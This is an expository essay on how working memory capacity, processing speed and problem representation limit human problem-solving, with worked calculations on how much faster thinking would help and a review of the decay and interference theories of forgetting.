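# Working memory and thinking speed as limits on human problem-solving, and what a faster reasoner would gain

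## Working memory, problem representation and two meanings of solving a problem better

Working memory keeps a small amount of information available for ongoing thought. It holds a handful of items at most, so people often work on a problem with only part of it in mind. Thinking is also slow. Either limit may be the reason a person fails at a hard problem or needs a week to solve it, and an observer may not be able to tell which.

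### One sum, in the head and on paper

To multiply 47 by 86 using the usual school method, a person multiplies 47 by 6 to get 282, multiplies 47 by 80 to get 3,760, and adds the two to get 4,042. Han, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Memory Updating and Mental Arithmetic*, count at least five steps in a problem of this size: two multiplications for each digit of the second number, then the addition. Carrying adds more steps. In 47 × 6, the solver works out 6 × 7 = 42, keeps the 2, carries the 4, works out 6 × 4 = 24, and adds the 4 to get 28.

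None of this is hard on paper, because the solver can write down 282 and stop thinking about it. Without paper, the solver has to remember 282 throughout the second multiplication, which has its own carry, along with both original numbers and which digit comes next. Remembering 282 is storage, while working out 8 × 7 is processing. The 282 is an intermediate result, meaning a value that solvers aren't given, need later, and must work out again if they forget it. Writing it down removes the need to store it mentally but doesn't speed up the processing, since the solver still has to recall that 8 × 7 is 56.

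Some of the load on working memory is easy to overlook. *Interactivity mitigates the impact of working memory depletion on mental arithmetic performance* describes how people adding up a long, scattered set of single digits silently repeat the running total to themselves and also have to keep track of which digits they have already counted.

### The parts of working memory, and how psychologists measure it

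Working memory is broader than short-term storage because it includes the ability to change what is held. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on* (Hitch, Allen and Baddeley, 2024) reviews the best-known model, which has three components. A "phonological loop" maintains speech-like material through silent repetition (rehearsal), a "visuospatial sketchpad" maintains images and locations, and a "central executive" directs attention and selects the next step. Someone multiplying in their head might repeat "two eighty-two" (the loop), picture the columns (the sketchpad) and work out that the next step is 8 × 4 (the executive).

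Working memory capacity is how much information a person can keep in mind while also processing. Researchers measure it with span tasks. In the version Han and colleagues used, each round has a person judge whether a sentence makes sense and then see a letter to remember. After three to seven rounds, the person recalls all the letters in order. Repeating back a list of digits is a simpler test that requires little processing.

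Research on working memory capacity often also discusses processing speed and fluid intelligence. Processing speed is how quickly a person completes simple mental operations, such as deciding whether two symbols match. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve novel problems that can't be solved from stored knowledge alone. Researchers usually measure it with a matrix test, which shows a grid of figures with one missing. The person has to find the rule and choose the figure that completes the grid. People with high working memory capacity also tend to do well on matrix tests, but researchers disagree about why.

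### Seven items or four chunks

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, put the span of immediate memory at about seven items. The number of items stays fairly steady even when the information in each varies a great deal. A binary digit carries one bit of information, a decimal digit about 3.3, and a word drawn at random from a list of a thousand about 10. If memory held a fixed amount of information, someone who could repeat seven decimal digits should manage about 23 binary digits but only two or three such words. In an experiment by Hayes that Miller reports, people managed about nine binary digits and about five words.

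Miller called these items chunks. A chunk is a group of elements that a person can hold as one item because of long-term knowledge. The letters FBICBSIBMIRS are twelve items to someone who sees only letters and four to someone who recognizes FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, defines a chunk more strictly, as a group of concepts that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use at the time.

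Chunking can greatly extend memory span. Miller describes how the psychologist Sidney Smith trained himself to group binary digits in threes and rename each group as a single octal digit, so that 101 became 5. Smith could already repeat 12 octal digits. Once he had learned the code well, he could repeat about 36 binary digits, and with groups of four or five he reached about 40. The gain can be explained by each chunk standing for more digits, without assuming that he held more chunks.

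Cowan's estimate is lower than Miller's, at three to five chunks for the average adult, with individuals ranging from about two to six. The estimates differ mostly because the two men were counting different things. In an ordinary list test, people rehearse and group items as they go, both of which increase how many they recall. Cowan gives the example of someone who recalls eight items by silently repeating five while holding only three in the focus of attention. Rehearsal can maintain roughly as much as a person can say in two seconds, and it uses little or none of the central capacity. Cowan therefore calls figures like seven "compound" estimates, because they combine the central limit with the strategies people use to get around it.

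To measure the limit alone, he looked for experiments that took the tricks away. In some, a large array appears too briefly for anyone to rehearse it. In others, people repeat a single word aloud throughout the list, which ties up the loop. He also looked for tasks in which performance suddenly gets slower or less accurate once there are more than about four items, and for indirect signs, such as the tendency to recall long lists in clusters of about that size. These quite different methods give similar estimates, which is the main reason to take four seriously. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026), a more recent review of the evidence, puts the limit at about three or four, and nearer three for verbal lists when people cannot rehearse.

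Miller probably would not have minded the correction, since he never insisted that seven was a constant of nature. At the end of his paper, he wrote that he suspected the sevens in different tasks were only a "pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

The estimate of four is also disputed. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, cite a research tradition begun by Juan Pascual-Leone that puts adult capacity at six or seven. They gave adults a task from that tradition and the brief visual arrays that supply much of the evidence for Cowan's estimate. The task from Pascual-Leone's tradition gave an estimate about one unit higher. They explain that people use one unit in the visual task to hold the procedure itself, and Cowan's count leaves this out. If they are right, a person doing 47 × 86 uses working memory to remember what to do as well as to remember the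 numbers. Other researchers reject the idea of a fixed number of slots. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes their view alongside the slot theory. On this view, people can spread a shared resource over any number of items, but they remember each one less precisely as the number grows.

Neither number applies directly to problem-solving. Cowan deliberately excluded tasks in which intermediate results compete with the stored items for space, as they do in most problem-solving. That suggests fewer than four places for the facts of the problem. But people solving real problems can rehearse and chunk, which raises the effective number. It seems safest to treat the limit as a few chunks and to ask how much each chunk contains.

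### Problem representation

A problem representation is the solver's internal picture of a problem's elements, their relations, the permitted moves and the goal. The idea comes mainly from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who described problem-solving as a search through possible states. Anderson (1993) explains that, on their account, the solver internally represents the available moves, what must be true before each move applies, and what each move changes.

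The Tower of Hanoi puzzle is a standard example. A player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks and three pegs, there are only 27 arrangements and at most three legal moves from each, so the whole puzzle can be drawn on a sheet of paper. Its branching factor, the average number of options a solver must consider at each step of a search, is just under three.

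Other puzzles are hard because people start with an incomplete representation, one that omits facts, possibilities or relations needed for the solution. Young (2022), in a summary of Newell and Simon's work, uses the example of the nine-dot puzzle, in which the solver must cross all nine dots of a three-by-three square with four straight lines, without lifting the pencil. Many people start by assuming that the lines must stay inside the square. The instructions don't include that rule, and following it makes the puzzle impossible to solve.

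A solver's representation of a problem can be incomplete for two reasons, which call for different remedies. The solver may never have considered the missing possibility, as with the nine-dot puzzle, or may have considered it and then forgotten it while thinking about something else. A small working memory directly explains the second case. It may also contribute to the first, since people can only notice a relation between things they have in mind together, but so might ignorance or a habit picked up from other puzzles.

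Capacity and representation also affect each other over time. Cowan argues that a person can form a new chunk quickly only by holding all its parts in the focus of attention at once, which limits the chunk to about four parts. But each part may already be a large chunk, and a finished chunk takes up one place regardless of its size. In principle, then, a person with a small working memory can gradually build a very rich representation of a problem. Each step is still limited, though, and someone facing a wholly unfamiliar problem has few existing chunks to build with.

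### Solvability and time to solution

"Better at solving problems" can mean two things. Solvability is whether a reasoner would reach the solution with unlimited time. Time to solution is how long a reasoner takes on a problem it can solve.

Suppose two people work out 47 × 86 on paper by the same method, and one writes and recalls twice as fast as the other. Both reach 4,042, and the only difference is that the faster one finishes in half the time.

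For a change in solvability alone, consider somebody who keeps searching for a nine-dot solution inside the square. More hours do not help, and neither does drawing the lines more quickly, because there is nothing in that space to find. Then the person realises that the lines may run past the dots. No mental operation has become any faster, and there was no earlier time to solution to improve on. A problem that was out of reach has come within it. (One could object that with truly unlimited time the person would have hit on this anyway. Perhaps so. Whether a reasoner can revise its own representation therefore matters a great deal to what extra time is worth.)

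The same working memory limit can slow a person down on one problem and stop them from solving a longer one. Suppose a person doing the sum mentally remembers 282 in only one attempt out of four, notices each failure and starts again. They will need four attempts on average, so the limit makes them slower. With two ten-digit numbers, the chance of getting through without forgetting anything may be so small that in practice they never finish. With paper, they could finish the longer sum, though it would be tedious.

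### Three ways to beat a human solver

A reasoner could outdo a person by running each mental operation faster, by holding more in working memory, or by starting from a better problem representation. Suppose the problem is 47 × 86. A faster reasoner recalls 8 × 7 = 56 in a fraction of the usual time. A reasoner with a larger working memory holds both factors, both partial products and all the carries in mind at once. A reasoner with a better representation sees that 47 is 50 − 3, so the answer is 4,300 − 258. This last method doesn't need unusual speed or much memory, and it may well be the quickest of the three.

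Because forgetting also happens over time, a mental speed-up can be uniform or selective. In a uniform speed-up, every mental process, including forgetting, runs *k* times faster. In a selective speed-up, mental operations run *k* times faster but the rate of forgetting stays the same.

As an invented example, suppose that multiplying 47 by 80 in the head takes 10 seconds and that 282, if the solver does not rehearse it, lasts for 6. The solver loses 282 before finishing the multiplication. Doubling the speed uniformly cuts the multiplication to 5 seconds but also cuts the life of 282 to 3, so the solver still loses it. If the doubling is selective, the multiplication takes 5 seconds and 282 still lasts for 6, so it survives. In general, suppose an operation takes time *T*, the item lasts for time *D*, and the speed rises by a factor of *k*. A uniform speed-up divides both times by *k*, so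 it doesn't change whether the item survives. A selective one reduces only the operation time, to *T/k*, and saves the item once *k* is larger than *T/D*.

A uniformly faster reasoner is therefore equivalent to the original reasoner with more clock time. It can meet deadlines that the original would miss, but it cannot solve any problem that the original would not eventually solve. A selectively faster reasoner might solve such problems, because it would lose fewer intermediate results. All of this assumes that the passage of time erases items from working memory, which psychologists have debated for decades without settling.

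### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single kind of study measures all three advantages. Researchers can use theory to calculate how much a given speed-up is worth for a problem with a certain structure, such as a search with a known branching factor, but not to determine which structure real problems have.

Laboratory experiments give better evidence about causes. A researcher can give similar people the same puzzle in two forms, one easier to picture than the other, and measure how much representation alone affects performance. A researcher can also occupy part of people's working memory with a second task while they solve problems. If performance drops, working memory was contributing. This shows the effect of having less working memory, but the gain from having more may not be the same size. Training studies, which try to increase capacity, and studies that let people write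 things down, so they have less to remember, give more direct evidence about that gain.

Timed tests and game records show what people do with more or less time. Extra time is the closest available approximation to a uniform speed-up, since the solver still forgets at the usual rate relative to their thinking. These tests and records provide little evidence about a selective speed-up, because no human has ever had one.

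Correlational studies compare people who already differ in capacity or speed. They cover the natural range of human ability, which experiments mostly cannot, but they provide only weak evidence about cause. Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023), in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, point out that intelligence might influence memory performance, rather than the reverse, or that something else, such as how hard people try, might raise both scores.

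Researchers can study very large differences in speed or memory only in artificial reasoners, which fall outside the human range. But these reasoners also differ from people in knowledge and in how they represent problems, so when one solves a problem that people cannot, its speed is only one possible reason.

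## Theory: what a given increase in speed can buy

A reasoner who thinks *k* times faster rarely gets *k* times as much done. Part of the work may not be thinking. The amount of thinking required may also grow so quickly with the length of the problem that even a huge speed-up lets the reasoner solve only slightly longer problems. Both effects are easy to calculate.

### When thinking is only part of the work

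Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and the researcher spends 80 of them thinking and 20 waiting for an instrument. Thinking ten times faster cuts the 80 days to 8 but doesn't shorten the wait, so the project takes 28 days and is finished about 3.6 times faster. Thinking a thousand times faster cuts the 80 days to about two hours, but the project still takes about 20 days, which is only about 5 times faster than the original 100.

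Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers in 1967. If thinking takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *k* times faster, the work takes (1 − *p*) + *p/k* of its old time, so

overall gain = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p/k*).

The gain stays below 1/(1 − *p*), however large *k* becomes. This limit is 2 if thinking takes half the time, 5 if it takes 80% and 100 if it takes 99%. Once a reasoner is very fast, *p* matters much more than any further increase in *k*.

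The share of research time spent thinking rather than waiting differs a lot between fields. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a paper on how far machine intelligence could improve itself, Yudkowsky (2013) suggests that doubling every astronomer's thinking speed would do little for astronomy, because astronomers would still have to wait for telescope time. He contrasts this with theoretical mathematics, where researchers are limited mostly by their own thinking. He thinks most research is closer to mathematics, and his evidence is that most laboratories close overnight. If instruments were the bottleneck, laboratories would keep them running while the researchers slept.

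Yudkowsky's observation is clever, but it doesn't prove very much. A cell culture keeps growing after everyone has gone home, so research may still be held up by a physical process while the laboratory is closed. His description would also fit a laboratory where thinking takes 80% of the time, and there even unlimited thinking speed would make the work at most five times faster.

He also expects money to move towards whatever is slowing the work, so faster thinking would lead to better instruments. In the example, if the researcher already thinks a thousand times faster, halving the wait to 10 days doubles the overall gain to about tenfold. He accepts, however, that building instruments is slow.

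Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same size. John Gustafson, another computer scientist, objected in 1988 that people with faster machines take on bigger tasks. Suppose the researcher still works for 100 days, with 20 days of waiting and 80 of thinking, but now thinks ten times faster. She gets through 800 days' worth of thinking at her old speed plus the 20 days of waiting, or 8.2 times the original work. At a thousand times the speed, the figure is about 800. These figures hold only if the extra thinking needs no extra waiting. They also measure the amount of thinking done, which can be a very poor guide to the number of problems solved.

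### The price of one more step

Suppose a solver has *b* options at every step and the solution lies *d* steps away. There are *b^d* sequences of moves to check. In the time that the original solver needs to check them all, a solver who is *k* times faster can check *k* × *b^d*. If that is enough to look *x* steps further, then *b^(d + x)* = *k* × *b^d*. Dividing both sides by *b^d* leaves *b^x* = *k*, so

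*x* = ln *k* / ln *b*.

| Speed-up | Extra steps if *b* = 2 | Extra steps if *b* = 4 | Extra steps if *b* = 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 10.0 | 3.9 |

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. A player who checked every line would therefore see about two moves further by thinking a thousand times faster, counting White's and Black's moves separately.

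Two extra steps can still decide whether someone solves a problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes a puzzle in which people trace a path through a grid and collect "gems" without visiting any point twice. In some versions, always going to the nearest gem works. In others it leads to a dead end, and the solver has to plan up to eight gems ahead. If a puzzle needs a five-gem plan, someone who plans four ahead may well get stuck, but planning seven ahead is no better than planning five. The formula gives the extra depth, but how much it helps depends on how far ahead the problem requires someone to plan.

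### Shrinking the search instead

Now suppose the solver thinks at the same speed but finds a better representation of a ten-step problem, one that rules out two of the four options at every step. The number of sequences falls from 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A solver with the old representation would have to be about a thousand times as fast to search all its sequences in the same time.

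Halving the branching factor matches a speed-up of about a thousandfold only when the problem has ten steps. With five steps, halving it cuts the time by a factor of 32, and with twenty, by a factor of over a million. A speed-up divides the time by the same number however long the problem is, whereas reducing the branching factor helps more as the problem gets longer.

Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives an extreme example. A person can see just by counting that 1,001 pigeons can't fit into 1,000 holes unless at least two share a hole. Programs that solve logic puzzles can receive the same problem as a long formula of true-or-false conditions, and the standard programs of the time would then try one arrangement after another. Large classes of such methods provably need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of pigeons.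 If each extra pigeon doubled the work, a program running a thousand times faster could handle about ten more pigeons in the same time.

The calculation leaves out the time it takes to find the better representation. Someone who spends a month finding it might have finished sooner by searching from the start. Ruling out options also helps only if the solution isn't one of them. In the nine-dot puzzle, keeping every line inside the square reduces the branching factor but makes the puzzle impossible to solve.

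Extra working memory, unlike extra speed, could reduce the amount of searching a problem requires. It might sometimes help a solver notice that two options always lead to the same position, so that only one needs to be searched. The benefit could be far larger than the extra capacity would suggest, but the arithmetic doesn't show how often this happens.

### Deadlines and rivals

A uniform speed-up has the same effect as having more time, so it doesn't change which problems a person could solve with unlimited time. Because time is limited in practice, it does bring new problems within reach. A problem that needs 1,000 years of one person's thinking would take ten years if that person thought a hundred times faster, which fits into a career. If the new problems require an exhaustive search, however, they are only slightly longer than the ones the person could already solve.

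Competition makes small differences in speed more valuable. If two people use the same method and one is 1% faster, the faster one always finishes first. Luck often matters too. Suppose each person has a constant chance of finding the answer in any given minute, and the faster person's chance is *k* times as high. The faster person then wins with probability *k*/(*k* + 1), which is two in three if they are twice as fast and ten in eleven if they are ten times as fast. If the winner gets a patent and the loser gets nothing, that advantage may be worth a lot, even if the loser would have had the same idea a week later.

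More capacity isn't always an advantage against a rival. Aaronson describes a 1985 result by Neyman about two players who repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other, for a number of rounds that both know. Both do better if they cooperate throughout. But a player has nothing to lose by betraying in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before that, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Neyman proved that if both players have too little memory to count the rounds, cooperation can be stable. The result requires both players to know about each other's limits, so it's hard to say how often it applies to people.

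A uniform speed-up can even do harm when the outside world keeps its old pace. Suppose a person has to remember 282 for 4 seconds while a slow calculator works out another number. If 282 lasts for 6 seconds without rehearsal, it survives. Double the speed of everything in the person's head and 282 lasts for only 3 seconds, while the calculator still takes 4. (Writing the number down avoids the problem, and so, probably, does repeating it.)

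### Bounded rationality and the cost of computing

Economists traditionally assumed that people choose the option that best serves their goals, as if finding it took no time or effort. Herbert Simon began the study of "bounded rationality", which is about how decision-makers with limited abilities make choices. On this view, people "satisfice", meaning that they set a standard and search until they find an option that meets it.

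Someone who satisfices, or accepts the first option that is good enough, can use extra speed to stop sooner or to set a higher standard. Setting a higher standard may not help very much. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, most of the extra thinking goes into small gains at the end.

Aaronson argues that even people with perfect information often could not work out the choice that classical economics expects of them, because the calculation would take too long. More broadly, he criticizes philosophers who lose interest in a calculation once they know it is possible in principle. He accepts that the difference between 10 and 20 seconds may matter only to engineers, but he thinks the difference between 10 seconds and 10^(10^10) seconds should interest philosophers too.

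One of his examples is the search for a mathematical proof. To find out whether a statement has a proof 1,000 binary symbols long, a computer could check all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. It would eventually get the right answer, but the stars would burn out long before it finished. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster could search for proofs of about 1,010 symbols. The word "solvability" therefore needs care, because in the strict sense it covers problems that no reasoner will ever solve by any method now known, at any plausible speed.

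Speed helps far more when the work grows as a power of the problem's size (polynomial growth) than when it grows exponentially. If a problem of size *n* takes *n^c* steps, a solver who is *k* times as fast can handle problems *k^(1/c)* times as large in the same time. Long multiplication of two *n*-digit numbers takes roughly *n*² steps, so a thousandfold speed-up lets someone multiply numbers about 32 times as long. If it took 2^*n* steps, the same speed-up would add only about ten digits.

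Closely related tasks can show both kinds of growth. In an example Aaronson borrows from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, most people can check fairly easily that 43 × 37 is 1,591, but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1,591. For long numbers, the best known methods of factoring on ordinary computers need vastly more steps than multiplication does. A much faster reasoner would therefore improve at both tasks, but much more at multiplication.

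These categories describe what happens as problems get large, and Aaronson acknowledges that they may not apply at the sizes people care about. For ten items, *n*³ is 1,000 and 2^*n* is 1,024. For fifty, *n*³ is 125,000 and 2^*n* is over a thousand trillion. The distinction may therefore be crucial for a large scientific problem but almost irrelevant for a small puzzle.

### Do people really search like this?

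Chess players mostly don't search exhaustively. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* notes that researchers believe expert players examine far fewer future positions than chess programs do. The search formula is still useful, but it needs a different value for *b*.

*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* includes a model of practised players at a four-in-a-row game on a board with 36 squares. The model's amount of search is based on an earlier study of real players. It extends its search 636 times and looks about five moves ahead. From an empty board, there are over 45 million sequences of five moves. A full five-move search would cover only about 636 sequences if there were 3.6 options at each move, so these players seem to consider roughly 3.6 options per move after ignoring the unpromising ones. At that rate, a thousandfold speed-up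 adds about five moves of lookahead, compared with about two if players considered every legal move. The conversion is rough, but it suggests that good judgement about what to ignore also makes speed more valuable.

People sometimes seem to check every path when they look only a few steps ahead. In *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources*, Snider, Lee and colleagues (2015) had people play a game in which a triangular grid of disks scrolled down a touchscreen. Bigger disks earned more points. At each row, the player touched one of the two disks just above the last one they had touched, so looking one row further ahead doubled the number of paths.

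The researchers compared people's scores with those of ideal players who looked a set number of rows ahead and replanned after a set number of rows. When the grid moved slowly, people scored about as well as an ideal player who looked four rows ahead and replanned at every row. They also matched one who looked five rows ahead but replanned only every three or four rows. This is roughly what we would expect if people could do a fixed amount of computation and each extra row used a lot of it. When the grid moved faster, people planned less far ahead and scored about 4% lower.

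People could have earned the same score with a clever shortcut, so the match doesn't prove that they used the same method. But Snider and colleagues also looked at individual moves, and found that people paid attention to small differences between disks and didn't simply go for the biggest ones. With two options per step and a few seconds to choose, checking everything nearby may be sensible.

### Harder problems and human effort

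Puzzles with a known level of computational difficulty provide a more direct test. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, used the knapsack problem, in which the solver is given items with different values and weights and must find the most valuable selection within a weight limit. No known method solves every knapsack problem in polynomial time.

Twenty people attempted eight of these puzzles twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt. The puzzles had only 10 to 12 items, according to a later review, *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, and the screen showed the total value and weight of the selected items. People found the best selection in 37% of attempts, but their answers were worth 97.4% of the maximum on average, compared with 85.3% for a randomly filled knapsack. Thinking faster would therefore have gained little for someone who needed only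 a nearly perfect answer.

On average, people submitted 14 different selections per attempt, out of about 1,400 ways to fill the knapsack. Trying 14 at random would have found the best one about 10% of the time. By a rough calculation from the paper's averages, a random searcher would need to try nearly 70 to match people's 37% success rate. Their judgement about what to try therefore helped them about as much as a fivefold increase in speed would help a random searcher.

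It is less clear whether more time would have helped them. Those who spent longer got slightly more valuable selections but were no more likely to find the best one. Almost everyone stopped before the four minutes were up, although they typically continued well after they had stopped making progress. This is weak evidence against the value of more time, because people may spend longer on the puzzles they find hardest. The payments also rewarded getting close rather than finding the best answer. Many people also didn't seem to know when they had found the best selection, since 31% of those who found it on their first attempt missed it on their second.

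The researchers measured difficulty against a simple rule, which is to add items in order of value per unit of weight. A puzzle's difficulty is the number of items the solver must choose in some other way before the rule correctly selects the rest, so it is zero if the rule works from the start. Success fell as this number rose. Murawski and Bossaerts suspect that working memory partly explains this, because harder puzzles require people to consider swapping several items at once. They didn't measure working memory, so this remains a guess, but there is another hint that memory mattered. A standard computer method solves such puzzles by filling in a table too large for people to hold in their heads, and the puzzles that take more work by this method were not noticeably harder for people. Thinking faster would not have let them use this method, though pencil and paper might have.

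Each person visited 3.6% of the possible selections, while the group of twenty together visited 42.1%. Extra people can therefore partly substitute for extra speed in a search, but not in work where each step depends on the result of the last. Yudkowsky thinks fast computers have their great advantage in that kind of work.

Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, tested whether the link between computational and human difficulty holds for problems other than the knapsack problem. They gave people yes-or-no versions of two other problems and compared the results with those of an earlier knapsack study. In the travelling salesperson problem, people had to decide whether a route through a set of cities could be shorter than a given length. In a logic puzzle, they had to decide whether switches could be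 set so that every light turned on.

They measure a single puzzle's difficulty by the gap between the target and the best possible result. If the shortest route is 100 miles long, it's easy to tell that a route under 200 miles exists and that one under 50 doesn't, but hard to tell for targets of 101 or 99. This measure explained 74% of the variation in accuracy between travelling salesperson puzzles and 47% between knapsack puzzles, but only 17% between the logic puzzles. Researchers can calculate a related measure without solving the puzzle. People spent longer on the puzzles it rated as hard and still got more of them wrong.

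Franco and colleagues conclude that people rule out whole groups of possibilities together, perhaps by using logical rules. In the travelling salesperson puzzles, people had up to 40 seconds to decide whether a short enough route through 20 cities existed, and they answered 85% correctly. They can't have checked the routes individually, because 20 cities allow more than 10¹⁶ of them. If people had just tried routes until time ran out, all the puzzles without a short enough route would have taken about equally long, but people answered faster when the target was clearly impossible.

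The experiment kept the number of cities and switches fixed, so it shows that people struggle with the same puzzles as computers, but it doesn't show how quickly their effort grows with the size of the puzzle. Murawski and Bossaerts did find that success fell as the number of items rose, but a range of 10 to 12 items is much too narrow to tell exponential from polynomial growth. How much a thousandfold speed-up would help depends heavily on which it is.

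More searching doesn't necessarily help if the quality of the search falls. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people knapsack puzzles after a placebo and after each of three stimulants. On two of the drugs, methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine, people spent clearly longer on each puzzle and made about six or seven more moves, but were no more likely to find the best selection. Each move improved their selection less, and their first full knapsack was more random. On methylphenidate, people spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as on the hardest ones after a placebo, and did no better. The study was not a test of speed, because the drugs didn't reliably make people move faster.

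## Why items are lost from working memory, and whether faster thinking would save them

Someone multiplying 47 by 86 in their head often forgets the 282 they got from 47 × 6 before they need it. Psychologists have two main explanations, decay and interference. In decay, items in working memory fade over time unless the person rehearses them. In interference, other material distorts the items or gets confused with them, and time alone doesn't make them fade. If decay is the cause, a faster solver could use the 282 before it faded. If interference is the cause, a faster solver would process the same digits in less time, but the digits would interfere just as much.

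### Losing intermediate results

Graham Hitch studied this kind of loss in *The Role of Short-Term Working Memory in Mental Arithmetic* (1978). People heard addition problems with two- or three-digit numbers and solved them in stages, such as units, then tens, then hundreds. Hitch varied the order in which they wrote down the answer. Someone who works out the units first but has to write the hundreds first must remember the units in the meantime, and people made more errors on results they had to hold like this. He explained the errors with a simple model in which people forget some of the starting numbers and intermediate results as they go through the stages.

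Both explanations of forgetting fit this result. Each extra stage of a sum takes time, and it also brings new digits to mind.

Timothy Salthouse gave speed a much larger role in *The Processing-Speed Theory of Adult Age Differences in Cognition* (1996). He argued that older adults do worse on many mental tests largely because their simple mental operations have slowed, and he proposed two mechanisms. In the "limited time" mechanism, early operations take so much of the available time that the person never finishes the later ones. In the "simultaneity" mechanism, the results of early operations are lost before the later results are ready, so the person never has both at once.

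Suppose a person has 20 seconds to calculate 47 × 86 and needs 8 seconds for the first multiplication, 10 for the second and 4 for the addition. They run out of time during the addition, however good their memory is. This is the limited time mechanism, and any kind of speed-up helps with it. In the simultaneity mechanism, the first product, 282, fades from memory before the addition, even without a deadline. Only a selective speed-up helps with that.

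Older adults who process information more slowly tend to have worse working memory. Menor (2026), in *Processing speed moderates the relationship between age and crystallized intelligence*, tested 233 people aged 51 to 94 and found a correlation of 0.69 between processing speed and verbal working memory. But both also declined with age, which would produce some correlation even if neither affected the other. Experiments on forgetting test more directly whether speed affects memory.

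### A theory of decay and refreshing

The time-based resource-sharing (TBRS) model is a decay theory that makes detailed predictions about speed. In *On the proper reading of the TBRS model*, Barrouillet and Camos (2014) explain how it applies to span tasks, in which people must remember a list while doing something else.

In this model, attention can do only one thing at a time. While a person attends to an operation, such as judging whether a digit is odd or even, everything they are holding in memory fades. When the operation ends, they turn back to the items and refresh them one by one. Then the next operation begins and all the items fade again. If an item becomes too weak to retrieve, the person can't refresh it, and it is lost.

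Forgetting therefore depends on cognitive load, which is the share of the available time during which the operations occupy attention. If each operation takes *a* seconds and a person performs *N* of them in *T* seconds, then

cognitive load = *aN/T*.

Suppose someone has to remember a series of letters, and in the 4 seconds after each letter a computer shows them four digits to judge. If each judgement takes half a second, the judgements take up 2 of the 4 seconds, so the load is 0.5. If the person judges twice as fast while the digits arrive at the same rate, the load falls to 0.25. In several studies, Barrouillet, Camos and their colleagues found that the number of items people could recall fell linearly as the load rose.

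A person can keep roughly as many items as they can refresh in the free time after each operation. In the example, the person has half a second free after each judgement. If refreshing takes a quarter of a second per item (an invented figure), they can keep two items. With judgements twice as fast, they have three quarters of a second free and can keep three. They may do slightly better, because items fade less during a shorter judgement and need less refreshing afterwards.

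Eight digits in 8 seconds produce the same load as four digits in 4 seconds. Barrouillet and Camos therefore expect the number of digits to make no difference if they arrive at a steady pace, and experiments have confirmed this. This prediction is surprising for a theory in which memories fade with time, and their critics think it contradicts the theory.

### How interference could do the same job

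*What Limits Working Memory Capacity?* (Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues, 2016) reviews the evidence for three explanations of the limit on working memory, which are decay, interference, and a limited resource that storage and processing share. It concludes that decay can't explain the limit, at least for verbal material, and that interference explains the evidence best, although that explanation has difficulties too.

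Interference can take several forms. A person may recall the wrong item because its position in the list was similar to that of the right one. Items may also distort one another because the brain stores them in overlapping patterns. Or a new item may take over a feature that it shares with an old one, leaving the old one incomplete. Oberauer and colleagues find better support for overlapping patterns than for lost features.

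Forgetting depends on what people process as well as how long they spend processing it. People forget more digits when they work with numbers than when they work with words, and the reverse is true when they have to remember words. Decay theorists have trouble explaining this, because both tasks should prevent rehearsal equally well. If forgetting depends on how similar the processed material is to the remembered material, mental arithmetic is close to the worst case, because the solver has to remember some numbers while calculating with others.

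Interference theorists can also explain the effect of cognitive load. *A test of interference versus decay in working memory* (Farrell, Oberauer and colleagues, 2016) describes a theory in which people use the gaps between operations to remove unwanted material from working memory. On this theory, longer gaps improve recall because people have more time to remove the digits they have just judged. The effect of load alone therefore can't show whether decay or interference causes forgetting.

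### Longer delays with nothing new to remember

A better test is to make people remember something for longer without giving them anything new to think about. In *Time does not cause forgetting in short-term serial recall*, Lewandowsky, Duncan and Brown (2004) trained people to recall lists at different speeds. When someone recalls a list slowly, the later items have to stay in memory longer, so if memories decay with time, those items should be harder to recall. But forgetting across the list was about the same at every speed.

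Defenders of decay replied that people could have refreshed the items with their attention even if they couldn't repeat them silently. They tested this with lists whose items arrived at irregular intervals. On some trials, people had to reproduce the rhythm as well as the items, to keep their attention busy without adding new items. Memory got worse with time only on those trials. This supports the reply, but people also had to remember the rhythm, which may have caused some interference.

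Oberauer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read words aloud between the letters they had to remember. Reading one word after each letter made recall worse. Saying the same word four times took longer but did not make recall any worse than saying it once, whereas reading three different words did. The extra time seems to have harmed recall only when people spent it reading new words.

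Repeating a familiar word may leave plenty of attention free for refreshing. Oberauer and Lewandowsky (2013), in *Evidence Against Decay in Verbal Working Memory*, used a more demanding task. People remembered six letters, and before and after each letter they did four difficult visual searches. Adding objects to the searches increased how long people had to hold the letters in memory by up to 100%, but recall was just as accurate. The same was true when people had to speak continuously, which prevented silent rehearsal.

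A similar experiment at the University of Geneva gave the opposite result. Students remembered five letters and checked three simple multiplications after each one. The multiplications were either in digits, such as 3 × 4, or in words, such as "three × four". Students took about 1.4 seconds to check a multiplication in words and 0.9 seconds to check one in digits, but they always had 0.8 seconds free afterwards. In trials without many arithmetic errors, they recalled 54% of the lists correctly when the multiplications were in words and 74% when they were in digits.

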